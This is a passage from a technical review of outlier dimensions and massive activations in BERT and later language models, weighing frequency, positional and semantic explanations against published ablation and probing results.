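The third step of the argument is also open to question. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so a model could widen the gap with larger weights in those calculations instead of larger activations. Sun and colleagues found that changing the normalisation in generative models can suppress massive activations while attention sinks remain, so a sink does not always need huge values in the hidden state. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reverses the order of causes. In the generative models it examines, sinks appear in the layers after massive activations begin, and it attributes them to those activations rather than to softmax. The two accounts may describe different stages, since softmax could create the pressure during training while the large values produce the sink in the finished model.

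### Common tokens have larger values

[SEP], full stops and commas also all appeared very often in BERT's training data. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary by frequency, and the full stop came second, the comma third, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th. The outliers may have more to do with a token's frequency than with its special role.

Puccetti and colleagues tested this idea in 2022. They used a stricter definition of an outlier dimension than Kovaleva and colleagues had. Its LayerNorm parameters had to be unusually large across the layers, and removing it had to reduce MNLI accuracy by at least five times the usual amount. In BERT-base, dimensions 308 and 381 qualified. The researchers then ran text from WikiText through the model and compared the size of each token's activation in one of these dimensions with the token's frequency in a corpus similar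 to BERT's training data.

The correlation with frequency reached about 0.5 in some layers, far higher than in randomly chosen dimensions. Excluding [CLS] and [SEP] did not remove the overall trend, so the two special tokens cannot be the whole explanation. The positive correlation is also further evidence against the claim about semantically central words, which tend to be rarer than words like "the" and "of".

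A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance. The measure was Pearson's correlation, which a few extremely common tokens can strongly influence, and the data still included full stops and commas after [CLS] and [SEP] were removed. It would help to know the result without punctuation, or with frequency ranks instead of frequencies.

The two dimensions also differ across layers. For dimension 381, the correlation is highest in the middle layers, and removing the dimension in layers 4 to 6 does the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and weak in the late ones, but removing the dimension in the late layers does the most damage to word prediction. Frequency may help explain the size of the values in dimension 308, but it does not explain why removing them does the most damage in the late layers.

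Fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI weakened the relationship, lowering the highest correlation from about 0.5 to 0.3. This suggests that the pattern comes from pre-training and partly survives fine-tuning, as the inheritance explanation predicts.

Puccetti and colleagues also looked at attention maps, which have one row for each token that attends and one column for each token that receives attention. A sink appears as a bright vertical stripe. In BERT, these stripes often fall on special tokens and punctuation. The tenth layer of BERT-base had such stripes for one MNLI example, and they disappeared when the researchers zeroed dimensions 308 and 381 throughout the model.

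They also measured 1,500 passages, since a single example could be unusual. Tokens with larger values in the two dimensions generally received more attention, although the correlation was negative in some of the first and last layers. The general pattern remained when the special tokens were left out, but it was less consistent across heads. The zeroing experiment is more direct evidence that the dimensions contribute to the stripes. Like the earlier ablations, though, it does not show whether the values at [SEP] alone would have been enough.

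Removing the dimensions would then leave the heads without their usual way of doing nothing, so they would have to mix in information from other words. This might explain some of the damage. Puccetti and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the model can no longer attend to special tokens.

Word frequency and the do-nothing account may be parts of one explanation. Kobayashi and colleagues found that more common words tend to have shorter f(x) vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length (the most common word has rank 1). The correlation was still 0.69 without special tokens, full stops and commas. Common tokens would therefore be good places to put spare attention. However, they found almost no correlation (0.06) between frequency rank and attention weight, so being common may make a token suitable as a sink but may not be enough to make it one.

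### Changing the separators and the words

The correlations cannot establish a cause, so Puccetti and colleagues pre-trained three versions of BERT-medium on differently prepared text. All three started from the same initial weights and trained for 327,500 steps on inputs of up to 256 tokens.

- In the first version, [SEP] followed every sentence.
- In the second, a single [SEP] followed each 256-token sequence, which made [SEP] about ten times rarer.
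- In the third, [SEP] followed every sentence, but the researchers replaced 50% of the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. They counted a token as common if it made up more than one in 100,000 tokens.

They then fine-tuned each version on MNLI and removed its outlier dimensions one at a time.

| MNLI accuracy (%) | [SEP] after each sentence | About ten times fewer [SEP] | Common words partly replaced |
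|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.8 |
| Without dimension 378 | 66.9 | 47.4 | – |
| Without dimension 281 | 78.8 | – | – |
| Without dimension 353 | – | – | 75.8 |
| Without dimension 362 | – | – | 74.4 |

When [SEP] was made rarer, the loss from removing dimension 378 rose from 12.7 points to 31.8. It should have fallen if the outliers came mainly from how often [SEP] appears. But the number of dimensions whose removal caused damage fell from two to one, and Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model relied more heavily on the one that remained. They conclude that [SEP] is part of a general frequency effect.

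The second version is a weak test of this, though, because [SEP] was still very common. It made up one in every 256 tokens, or about 0.4%, which is roughly 390 times the researchers' threshold for a common token. Every input also still contained a [SEP] that could receive spare attention. The experiment shows that BERT can develop a damaging outlier without a separator after every sentence, but it doesn't show what would happen if [SEP] were rare or absent.

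Changing the ordinary words had a much larger effect. In the third version, the worst loss was 2.4 points, even though [SEP] still followed every sentence and kept its special role. A frequent special token was therefore not enough to produce a very damaging outlier dimension. This result is the experiment's best evidence that frequency matters more than special status.

However, the third model was already 2.8 points worse at the task than the first before outliers were removed. Replacing common words with random rare ones changes the word frequencies, but it also makes the text less grammatical and harder to predict. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that removing outliers may have done less damage partly because the model was weaker. The 2.8-point difference is small compared with losses of 12.7 and 31.8, but accuracy after fine-tuning may not reflect everything that changed during pre-training.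 A better control would disrupt the text equally while keeping the original word frequencies, for instance by shuffling some of the words.

Another problem is that the researchers removed the third model's two dimensions, 353 and 362, only separately. Removing both together might do much more damage, as it does with 308 and 381 in BERT-base. There was also only one model per condition, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

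The first two versions started from the same initial weights and trained on different inputs, yet both developed an outlier at dimension 378. The third version also started from those weights, but its outliers were at dimensions 353 and 362. Both the initial weights and the training data may therefore affect which dimensions become outliers.

Puccetti and colleagues leave open whether special tokens are connected to outliers because of their role or just because they are so common. Separating these explanations would require testing a common token with no special role and a special token that appears in only a small fraction of inputs.

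They found no outlier dimensions in a protein model or an audio model, and think the reason may be that each has a vocabulary of only 30 to 40 tokens. This fits the frequency account, but the models differ from BERT in many other ways, and the researchers found outliers in a vision transformer, which has no vocabulary of words.

### Position as a rival cause

BERT's input vector for each token is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for the sentence it belongs to, and one for its position, called the position embedding. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, argue that the outliers start in the position embeddings.

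They looked for dimensions that repeatedly held the highest or lowest value in a token's row, using 10,000 sentences from each of two datasets. In BERT-base, dimension 557 held the lowest value in 96.6% of rows. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 held the highest value in every row and dimension 77 the lowest in 88.2%. Puccetti and colleagues study the same two RoBERTa dimensions, but their BERT-base dimensions are 308 and 381, not 557. The different criterion or a different checkpoint could explain this, since outlier positions vary between versions of BERT-base.

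Luo and colleagues found that dimension 557 was already extreme at the input, in the position embedding for the first position, which [CLS] always occupies. It was not extreme in the embeddings for other positions, sentences or tokens. Dimension 557 also had one of the six largest gains in the first LayerNorm of each of the first ten layers. They propose that training led LayerNorm to preserve the distinctive value at the first position and, because LayerNorm uses the same parameters for every token, this made the dimension extreme everywhere.

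This would be a compromise for the hypothesis, in which a value begins at [CLS] and ends up as a column across tokens, but it is incomplete because a gain cannot copy a value from [CLS] to another token. A gain only multiplies what is already in each token's own row, so the other rows must also have had unusual values in dimension 557, or received them from a bias or another part of the network.

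There is less reason to focus on the classification token in RoBERTa. Dimension 588 was the largest entry in 99.8% of its position embeddings from the fourth position onwards. The dimension therefore stands out at nearly every position before the first layer, without having to spread from the start of the text.

Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict each token's position from its row. They defined a dimension's contribution as the absolute value of its activation multiplied by the probe's weight, and the outlier dimensions contributed the most. But a large activation increases this measure by definition, even if it is the same at every position and so cannot help distinguish positions. The probe was also nearly perfect in the first three layers and less accurate in higher layers, while the outliers persisted.

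Their most direct test was to pre-train RoBERTa-base twice, with and without position embeddings. The normal version developed an outlier at dimension 81, which held the highest value in 82.6% of rows. The version without position embeddings had no such outliers, but it was also a much worse language model. It had no information about word order, and its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. This confound is far more serious than the 2.8-point difference in the frequency experiment, since nearly anything that BERT-style models learn from context might disappear without word order.

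Puccetti and colleagues replied that both causes may contribute. They expected position embeddings to matter more in the early layers. Dimensions 381 in BERT and 588 in RoBERTa are most disruptive in about layers 4 to 6, while 308 in BERT and 77 in RoBERTa are most disruptive in layers 10 and 11. This is suggestive, but a dimension's values don't necessarily come from the layer where it matters most.

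Experiments on generative models have come closer to separating the effect of the first position from that of the special token that usually occupies it. Barbero and colleagues found that when a model always saw a start token at the first position in training, removing the token afterwards also removed the attention sink. A model trained without a start token still developed a slightly weaker sink at the first position. A sink can therefore be tied to either a particular token or a position, depending on how the model was trained. The experiment measured only attention sinks, so the outlier dimensions would need a separate test.

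### Frequency in newer models

Outlier dimensions also occur in newer models that generate text, where their link to frequency is clearer but takes a different form. Macocco and colleagues, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied eight such models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, from which the model predicts the next word. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value over all passages was among the most extreme 1% of activations in the layer.

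Each of the eight models had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions. The measurements came from the final token of ordinary text, so these dimensions cannot have been identified as outliers because of large values at the start token itself. A model can also have outlier dimensions without BERT's kind of position embedding. Llama 3 8B, one of the eight, encodes position by rotating the queries and keys.

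In five of the models, the outlier dimensions biased predictions toward common words. Setting 36 dimensions of Pythia-12B to zero lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only those 36 dimensions kept, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and "the" accounted for 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model.

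The push towards common words hardly depends on context. When Pythia correctly favoured "States", its outlier dimensions still pushed strongly towards "the", but the other 5,084 dimensions outweighed them. Values this constant could stand out in any task without carrying information about that task.

Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often after they removed the outlier dimensions. One possible reason for the difference is that they zeroed the dimensions in every layer, while Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer, and most of the last-layer outliers were not outliers earlier in the network. Another is that the activations in BERT correlate with the frequency of the token the model is reading, while in the newer models they affect the frequency of the token it predicts.

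The frequency effect did not hold in every model either. Removing the outlier dimensions from OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lowered accuracy by less than half a point, and removing them from StableLM-12B made its predictions less varied rather than more varied.

Training checkpoints from Pythia suggest that the model learned to favour common words before its outlier dimensions took on that function. After 500 steps, it already predicted common words too often, but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing it did not affect accuracy. By step 4,000 it had 38 outlier dimensions, and removing them lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. At step 64,000, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by 5.4 points.

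## What probing shows about the classification token and semantically central words

The largest activations tend to occur at common tokens, which counts against the claim about semantically central words. Probing studies have found that probes can identify the main word of a sentence from BERT's hidden states, and that a few numbers in the [CLS] row can be enough to classify a text. These findings do not show that activations are large at central words or at [CLS], because probes do not measure the size of activations.

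### Parse trees as distances

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether a model's hidden states contain the grammatical structure of a sentence. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "the surgeon operated on the boy", the first "the" depends on "surgeon", and "surgeon" depends on "operated". The main verb, called the root, depends on nothing. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, and a word's depth is its distance from the root. "Operated" has a depth of 0, "surgeon" 1, and the first "the" 2.

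The probe is a matrix B that maps each word's row h to a new vector Bh. Hewitt and Manning trained one matrix to match distances and another to match depths:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

‖Bhᵢ‖² ≈ number of links between word i and the root

The same matrix has to work for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning trained it on parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank by minimising the absolute difference between the two sides, and left the language model unchanged. They used squared distances and lengths because these worked better than unsquared ones.

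A sentence's main word is the root of its syntax tree and has a depth of zero, so a successful depth probe gives it the shortest vector. *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics for Understanding the Mechanisms of Pretrained Language Models* (Li, Yin and Lin, 2023) confirms that structural probes usually set the root's depth to zero, following the annotation conventions of the treebanks. The paper shows that choosing zero or a positive number changes which geometry its probe favours, and uses a depth of 1 for its own variant. The root's short vector therefore partly results from how researchers number the tree.

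In layer 7 of BERT-base, the word with the shortest transformed vector under the depth probe was the true root in 88.0% of test sentences. In layer 16 of BERT-large, the bigger of the two main versions, it was the root in 90.1%. Some of this success does not require understanding the sentence, because roots are usually verbs and recognising a likely verb helps to find the root. The probe found the root 54.3% of the time from word vectors that ignored context, and 64.4% of the time when an untrained network mixed those vectors at random.

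### Why the probe does not measure large activations

The length of Bh can be very different from the size of the numbers in h. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions, and B ignores the first and copies the second. If the second dimension is 0 at "operated", 1 at "surgeon" and 1.41 at "the", the squared lengths are 0, 1 and about 2, which match the words' depths in the parse tree. The probe would produce the same lengths whether the first dimension was 200 at "operated", 200 at "the" or 0.2 everywhere.

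Large values can also cancel. If the matrix B subtracts one dimension from another, a root with 200 in both gets a transformed length of zero. In the distance probe, any dimension with the same value at every word, however large, disappears from hᵢ − hⱼ before the matrix is applied. Dimension B in the earlier example therefore has no effect on the predicted distances.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, illustrates a case in which the distances between word vectors reveal the syntax tree only after the probe transforms the vectors. Even then, the match is approximate. A perfect match would make every link in the tree the same length, but *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) reports that the average squared length of a link differs systematically between types of grammatical relation.

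Hewitt and Manning found that their probe's matrix B needed a rank of only about 64 to 128 for the probe to reach its full accuracy, so grammatical structure takes up a small part of BERT's representation. The rank counts directions, each of which can combine many numbered dimensions, so a low rank doesn't imply a small set of special dimensions.

The probe also does not cover special tokens. Hewitt and Manning matched BERT's rows to the words and punctuation marks of the treebank, averaging the rows where BERT had split a word into pieces, and [CLS] and [SEP] do not appear in the treebank. The structural probe is thus good evidence that BERT's hidden states contain information about the root, but it is not evidence that the root, or any special token, has a large activation.

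### The classification token and the root word

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, compared [CLS] and the root directly. They called both tokens "prominent" and considered them good candidates for where BERT might store an abstract summary of a sentence. They ran 6,507 sentences from GUM, an English corpus with annotated parse trees, through BERT-base. When BERT split the root word into pieces, they used the first piece.

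For [CLS], they recorded the output of the pooler, a small extra layer that processes the final [CLS] row before it reaches a classifier. For the root, they recorded the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 3, 6 and 11. They then looked for principal components in these outputs. The first component is the direction in which the vectors vary the most, and each later one is the direction with the most remaining variance.

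| Representation | Variance in first component | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS], pooler output | over 50% | 76% |
| Root word, layer 11 | 25% | 36% |
| Root word, layer 6 | 5% | 10% |
| Root word, layer 3 | 3% | 8% |

Nikolaev and Padó interpret the rising percentages as a sign that BERT discards more and more information as it processes a sentence. Comparing [CLS] with the root is less straightforward because [CLS] is the same token in every sentence, while the root can be "have", "said", "know" or thousands of other words. The root's vectors would therefore be expected to vary in more directions, especially in early layers. At layer 3, the leading components mostly separated particular verbs. The pooler is also an additional trained layer with no counterpart in the measurements of the root.

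#### Sentence length and meaning

To find out what the components represent, Nikolaev and Padó read the sentences with the highest and lowest scores on each. They found few coherent groups based on meaning. For [CLS], short conversational replies such as "Probably" and "Sure" scored low on the second component. Short quotations scored low on the third, and first-person narration scored high. These distinctions would help BERT judge whether one sentence follows another in a text, which was one of its original training tasks.

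Sentence length correlated with the third [CLS] component (0.57) and, for root words, with the first component (−0.62 at layer 6 and 0.57 at layer 11). But length explains only a small part of the first [CLS] component, which accounts for more than half of the variance. That component's correlation was only −0.26 with length and −0.10 with the number of rare words. Its highest scores went to short phrases without a verb, such as "High school career", and its lowest mostly to long sentences with rare words.

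The evidence against a role for meaning is also inconclusive. Nikolaev and Padó acknowledge that they judged the groups by eye and looked only at the extremes of each component, so they could have missed differences in meaning among the sentences in between. Still, their results don't support the idea that BERT marks [CLS] or the root with a clear signal of the sentence's meaning.

#### Redundancy and magnitude

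Nikolaev and Padó also found that the 768 pooler outputs for [CLS] were "extremely intercorrelated". Many of them rise and fall together from sentence to sentence, so a few would be enough to predict most of the rest. This redundancy can occur whether the outputs are large or small. If all 768 switched together between 0.1 and −0.1, one component would explain 100% of the variance even though no output was larger than 0.1.

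Principal components are also a poor way to find large, stable activations, because they capture variance and a constant value adds none.

The pooler ends with the tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. The strong first component at [CLS] therefore cannot come from a massive activation in the pooler's output, although the [CLS] row that enters the pooler could contain larger values. Nikolaev and Padó do not report activation sizes for either token.

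### Useful single dimensions of [CLS]

A dimension can also be useful to a classifier without being large. In *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, Matton and de Oliveira (2019) tested how well BERT-base could classify texts using only one or five dimensions of the [CLS] row. They used film reviews from IMDB, classified as positive or negative; news stories from AG-news, classified into four topics; and encyclopedia entries from DBpedia, classified into 14 categories.

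For each dataset, they compared the original BERT with a fine-tuned copy by training a simple classifier on the chosen dimensions in each model. They first picked the single dimension that gave the best accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Then they added dimensions one at a time in the same way.

| Accuracy (%) | IMDB | AG-news | DBpedia |
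|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 7.1 |
| Original BERT, best dimension | 67.0 | 43.5 | 17.7 |
| Original BERT, best five | 77.4 | 70.3 | 53.7 |
| Original BERT, all 768 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 99.0 |
| Fine-tuned, best dimension | 93.7 | 83.6 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, best five | 93.8 | 94.3 | 99.0 |
| Fine-tuned, all 768 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 99.3 |

After fine-tuning, one dimension of the [CLS] vector classified film reviews as positive or negative as accurately as all 768 together. This is weak evidence for a few special dimensions at [CLS], because many others did nearly as well. About 7% of the dimensions, or roughly 54, each gave an accuracy above 93% on IMDB. Only one exceeded 93.6%, and such a small gap gives little reason to treat it as special.

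Matton and de Oliveira chose these dimensions for how accurately they classify, which does not depend on how large their activations are. A dimension that is 0.1 for every negative review and 0.2 for every positive one would classify perfectly. A large activation that stays the same across reviews, as the hypothesis predicts at [CLS], would do no better than guessing.

Much of the best dimensions' usefulness also comes from fine-tuning, which raised the best single-dimension accuracy on IMDB from 67.0% to 93.7%. Matton and de Oliveira do not compare the dimension numbers across the three datasets, so it is unclear whether the same dimension was best on more than one. Even if it was, that would not show that the dimension had large activations.

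Fine-tuning also increased the share of variance in the [CLS] rows that the leading principal components explained. The number of components that gained share roughly matched the number of classes. One component gained for IMDB's two classes, four for AG-news's four, and about 13 for DBpedia's 14. This makes sense because separating two groups takes one direction and separating 14 takes at most 13. A dimension may therefore vary a lot in a fine-tuned model because it helps separate that task's labels, rather than because a special token always has a large value there.

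### Words that predict the lengths of other words

More recently, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, do look at size, but for each token's whole row. They measure the row's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. They then take one token in a text and compute the cosine of the angle between its row and every other row, which measures how closely the two rows point in the same direction. Finally, they fit a straight line that predicts the rows' lengths from these cosines.

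If the fit is good, the token is called a magnet. Rows that point in a similar direction tend to be long for an attracting magnet and short for a repelling one. The magnet's strength is R², the share of the variation in length that the line explains. Values of 0.7 to 0.8 were common.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 100 English paragraphs of about 200 words each in BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models (Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B). In early layers, function words such as "the" and "was" tended strongly to be repelling magnets. The correlation between magnet strength and whether a word was a function or content word reached about 0.8, then declined in later layers.

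The fitted line predicts that a repelling magnet will have the shortest row in the text, because a token's row points in exactly the same direction as itself. If function words are strong repelling magnets, content words should tend to have longer rows in those layers. This difference applies to nouns, verbs and adjectives in general, not specifically to the word that matters most in a sentence, so it gives little support to the claim about central words.

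A long row does not imply a large activation either. A row of 768 ones has a length of about 27.7, and so does a row with 27.7 in one dimension and zeros in the rest, but only the second has an activation that stands out. Liu and colleagues do not break the lengths down by dimension.

For the four generative models, Liu and colleagues' method also excludes the first position, where the largest activations usually occur. Early tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, so they gave each paragraph to the model twice in a row and measured only the second copy, where every token can draw on the whole paragraph.

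LayerNorm offers another possible explanation for the patterns in BERT. Liu and colleagues see no clear reason in the transformer architecture for length to depend on direction. However, BERT's LayerNorm gives every row a length of about 27.7 before it applies the gains and biases, so differences in length between the rows of a hidden state must come from those learned parameters. For example, a row that points in a similar direction to the biases will become longer. Dimensions 308 and 381 have extreme gains and biases in many layers, so they may contribute to the patterns, but this would need a separate test.

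#### After fine-tuning

When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, words that matter to the task became more prominent. In a model trained to judge sentiment, words such as "stunning" and "compelling" were strong attracting magnets at layer 10. In a model trained to find the answer to a question in a passage, the answer was unusually repelling in layers 9 to 12. At layer 12 the rank-biserial correlation was −0.999, where −1 would mean that every answer token was more repelling than every non-answer token.

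These results show that fine-tuning can change the geometry around important words, but in opposite directions. Attracting magnets should have long rows and repelling ones short rows, so the sentiment words should have some of the longest rows in their texts and the answers some of the shortest. A consistent large value at central words would not produce both. The important words also change with the task, whereas the hypothesis depends on something that stays the same across tasks.

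Liu and colleagues tested whether magnets matter by zeroing the entire rows of strong ones, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random rows. Their other task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on.

| Accuracy after zeroing rows (%) | Sentiment, random rows | Sentiment, magnets | Tagging, random rows | Tagging, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, repelling magnets | 77.9 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 6.8 |
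| Layer 12, attracting magnets | 90.4 | 69.6 | 92.9 | 90.2 |

The paper reports accuracy without zeroing as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment. These figures may be swapped, because tagging accuracy was still 94.9% after the researchers zeroed rows in layers 10 and 11.

Early repelling magnets clearly matter for tagging. But the magnets can include special tokens, which complicates the conclusion that late attracting magnets matter because of their meaning. A standard BERT classifier uses only the final [CLS] row. If Liu and colleagues zeroed rows in the output of layer 12, removing "stunning" could not affect the classifier, because no later attention block would carry the change to [CLS]. The drop to 69.6% would have to come from texts in which [CLS] was one of the magnets. Repeating the test with [CLS] and [SEP] left intact would settle whether the drop came from special tokens.

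### Topic words in Gemma-2

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that some of the largest dimensions in language models respond to particular subjects. This is the strongest candidate example of large activations at meaningful words. Their main example is Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 2,304 dimensions, which they tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects.

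For each subject, they ranked the dimensions by a score:

score of dimension j = average over layers and questions of | average of dimension j over all tokens |

Dimension 334 ranked first in biology, mathematics, chemistry and computer science. Roh and colleagues call it a topic marker because its highest values among ordinary words often occur at words such as "biology" and "mathematics". The values for one biology question about lipids, averaged over all layers, add detail to this description.

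| Token | Dimension 334 |
|---|---|
| start token | 2,043.9 |
| "The" (first word) | 325.6 |
| "lipids" | 148.3 |
| "biology" | 147.3 |
| "school" | 131.3 |
| "hydrophobic" | 123.7 |
| "the" | 120.8 |
| "questions" | 118.0 |
| question mark | 116.0 |
| "about" | 115.7 |

The start token's value is nearly 14 times that of "biology". The next highest value is at "The", which fits the finding that massive activations in LLaMA 2 tend to occur at words with little meaning. "Biology" is only 22% higher than a later "the", and a question mark reaches 116. The dimension may respond somewhat to topic words, but its values are large at words of every kind.

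The value at "biology" may also be less stable than it looks. It is 147.3 in both of the biology questions that Roh and colleagues show in full, but both begin with the same instructions, which name the subject. Gemma's tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so a word must have the same activations whenever the text before it is the same. For the same reason, "school" has a value of 131.3 in both biology questions and in two mathematics questions. To test its stability, the researchers would need to put "biology" in different sentences and at different positions.

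By the usual definition, "biology" does not have a massive activation either. Its value is above 100, but it is only about 126 times the average score of all dimensions on the biology questions (1.17). The start token's value is about 1,750 times that average. This comparison is rough because the definition uses the median of a single hidden state, while these figures are averaged over layers.

#### What the start token contributes

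The score averages over all tokens, including the start token, so a dimension can score high because of one very large value. Dimension 535, which ranks sixth in biology, is probably an example. In the two biology questions, its value is 932.1 at the start token but at most 15.2 at any other token. In a 100-token question, the start token alone would add 9.3 to the average. Dimension 535's score lies between 10.97 and 16.96, the scores of the tenth- and fifth-ranked dimensions, so the start token could account for more than half of it. Without the start token, the dimension might drop out of the top ten.

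Dimension 334, by contrast, has a score of 115.16 in biology, and the start token would add about 20 of that in a 100-token question. The average over the remaining tokens would still be roughly 96, far above that of a typical dimension. Gemma-2 therefore seems to have one dimension that stands out across subjects largely because of a special token and another that would stand out without it, and central words aren't needed to explain either.

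Roh and colleagues also set single dimensions to zero throughout the model. Removing the dimension whose loss hurt accuracy most in each subject lowered Gemma's average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0%. Like the BERT ablations, this zeroed the dimension at every token, so it does not show whether the dimension mattered more at the start token or at the words.

#### Dimensions for particular subjects

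Some lower-ranked dimensions respond more clearly to content. Dimension 2106 reached about 43 at "ATP" and 41 at "phosphorylation" in a question on how cells produce energy, and 48.6 at "acids" in the question on lipids. In the biology dataset, 73 of its 100 highest values were at biology terms, while in the mathematics dataset most were at general words. Its variance was also higher in biology (80.5) than in mathematics (33.5).

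The evidence for dimension 1046, which Roh and colleagues link to numbers and mathematical symbols, is harder to interpret. They rank dimensions by absolute size but list the tokens with the highest signed values, which may be the least negative ones. In a question about the area of a triangle, the highest value in dimension 1046 is 0.4, at the digit "2". The tenth highest is −6.3, so every remaining token is at −6.3 or lower. The dimension distinguishes digits from other tokens here, but several digits have some of its smallest absolute values.

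Removing a dimension that scores high in one subject hurts performance on that subject more than removing the dimension with the same rank from another subject. For dimensions ranked third, the drops were 5.2 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. This supports the idea that some large dimensions contain information about a subject. It also makes them poor candidates for explaining why the same dimensions stand out in every task, because a value that is high at "ATP" in a biology question cannot be the constant signal that the hypothesis requires. These words are also topic terms, not necessarily the central words of their sentences. Neither Roh and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues found a large activation that stays at a sentence's central word when the surrounding text changes.

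## Eight models fine-tuned on five tasks

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five tasks and found that in some models a few dimensions stood out in every fine-tuned copy. However, they looked for dimensions that vary a lot from text to text, and a large activation that stays the same would not produce that variation.

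### Which dimensions recur

Four of the models read text in both directions: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT). The other four generate text: GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. All five tasks come from GLUE and have two possible answers. Three of them, SST-2, QNLI and RTE, appeared earlier in this report. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP does the same with questions. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each task with four random seeds, producing 20 fine-tuned copies of each model.

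For each copy, they recorded one last-layer vector per validation text and computed each dimension's variance across those texts. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average for all dimensions. In a model with 768 dimensions, an outlier therefore accounts for at least 0.65% of the total variance, and at most 153 dimensions can be outliers.

Rudman and colleagues say this definition follows Kovaleva and colleagues and Puccetti and colleagues, but both of those teams selected dimensions by their LayerNorm parameters. Puccetti and colleagues did use a factor of five, but they applied it to the loss of accuracy after removal. A dimension that meets one of these criteria may not meet the others.

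GPT-2 and RoBERTa each had dimensions that qualified as outliers in all 20 copies, and GPT-2's three leading outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, no dimension qualified in more than 70% of the copies. The table gives the number of dimensions that qualified at least once and the average variance of the most variable one.

| Model | Outlier dimensions before fine-tuning | After | Largest variance before | After |
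|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 62 | 0.10 | 4.87 |
| ALBERT | 3 | 60 | 3.74 | 9.30 |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 25 | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 | 0.02 | 13.45 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 4 | 13.49 | 61.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 | 32.71 | 9.85 |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 | 12.15 | 6.48 |

BERT had two outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and 62 afterwards, so at least 60 were new. Part of the increase arises because the second count pools 20 sets of weights, while the first uses only one. But the largest variance also rose almost fiftyfold, which pooling cannot explain.

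Rudman and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions from pre-training persist regardless of the task or seed. That holds well for GPT-2 but not for Pythia-160M, which by their counts went from 35 outlier dimensions to 27 after fine-tuning. At least eight of the original 35 were not outliers in any of the 20 fine-tuned copies. The paper also describes the Pythia models as having far fewer outlier dimensions than the BERT-style models, although Pythia-410M has 129, the most of the eight models.

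Pythia is also unusual in that its large models have isotropic embeddings, meaning vectors spread evenly in all directions, as Machina and Mercer (2024) found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. The transformer design therefore does not always produce a few dominant dimensions.

### One dimension as a classifier

If a dimension varies this much, its value might depend on the answer to the task. To find out, Rudman and colleagues tried to do each task with the most variable dimension alone:

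1. They took 500 vectors from the training data, found the dimension with the highest variance, and computed its average μ.
2. They set a threshold at μ + ε and gave one answer to every text above it and the other answer to every text at or below it.
3. They tried every ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, in both directions, and kept the version with the best training accuracy.
4. They measured that version's accuracy on the validation data.

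They later repeated this for every dimension, which shows how accurate the best one is. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tasks. Always giving the more common answer would score about 57%.

| Accuracy (%) | Full model | Most variable dimension | Best dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 | 87.7 |
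| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 | 81.9 |

Using only a model's most variable dimension lowers accuracy by an average of 2.85% for GPT-2 and 16.33% for BERT. These drops are relative, so BERT's is about 14 percentage points. On SST-2, GPT-2 classifies 91.69% of film reviews correctly with one dimension and 91.77% with the full model.

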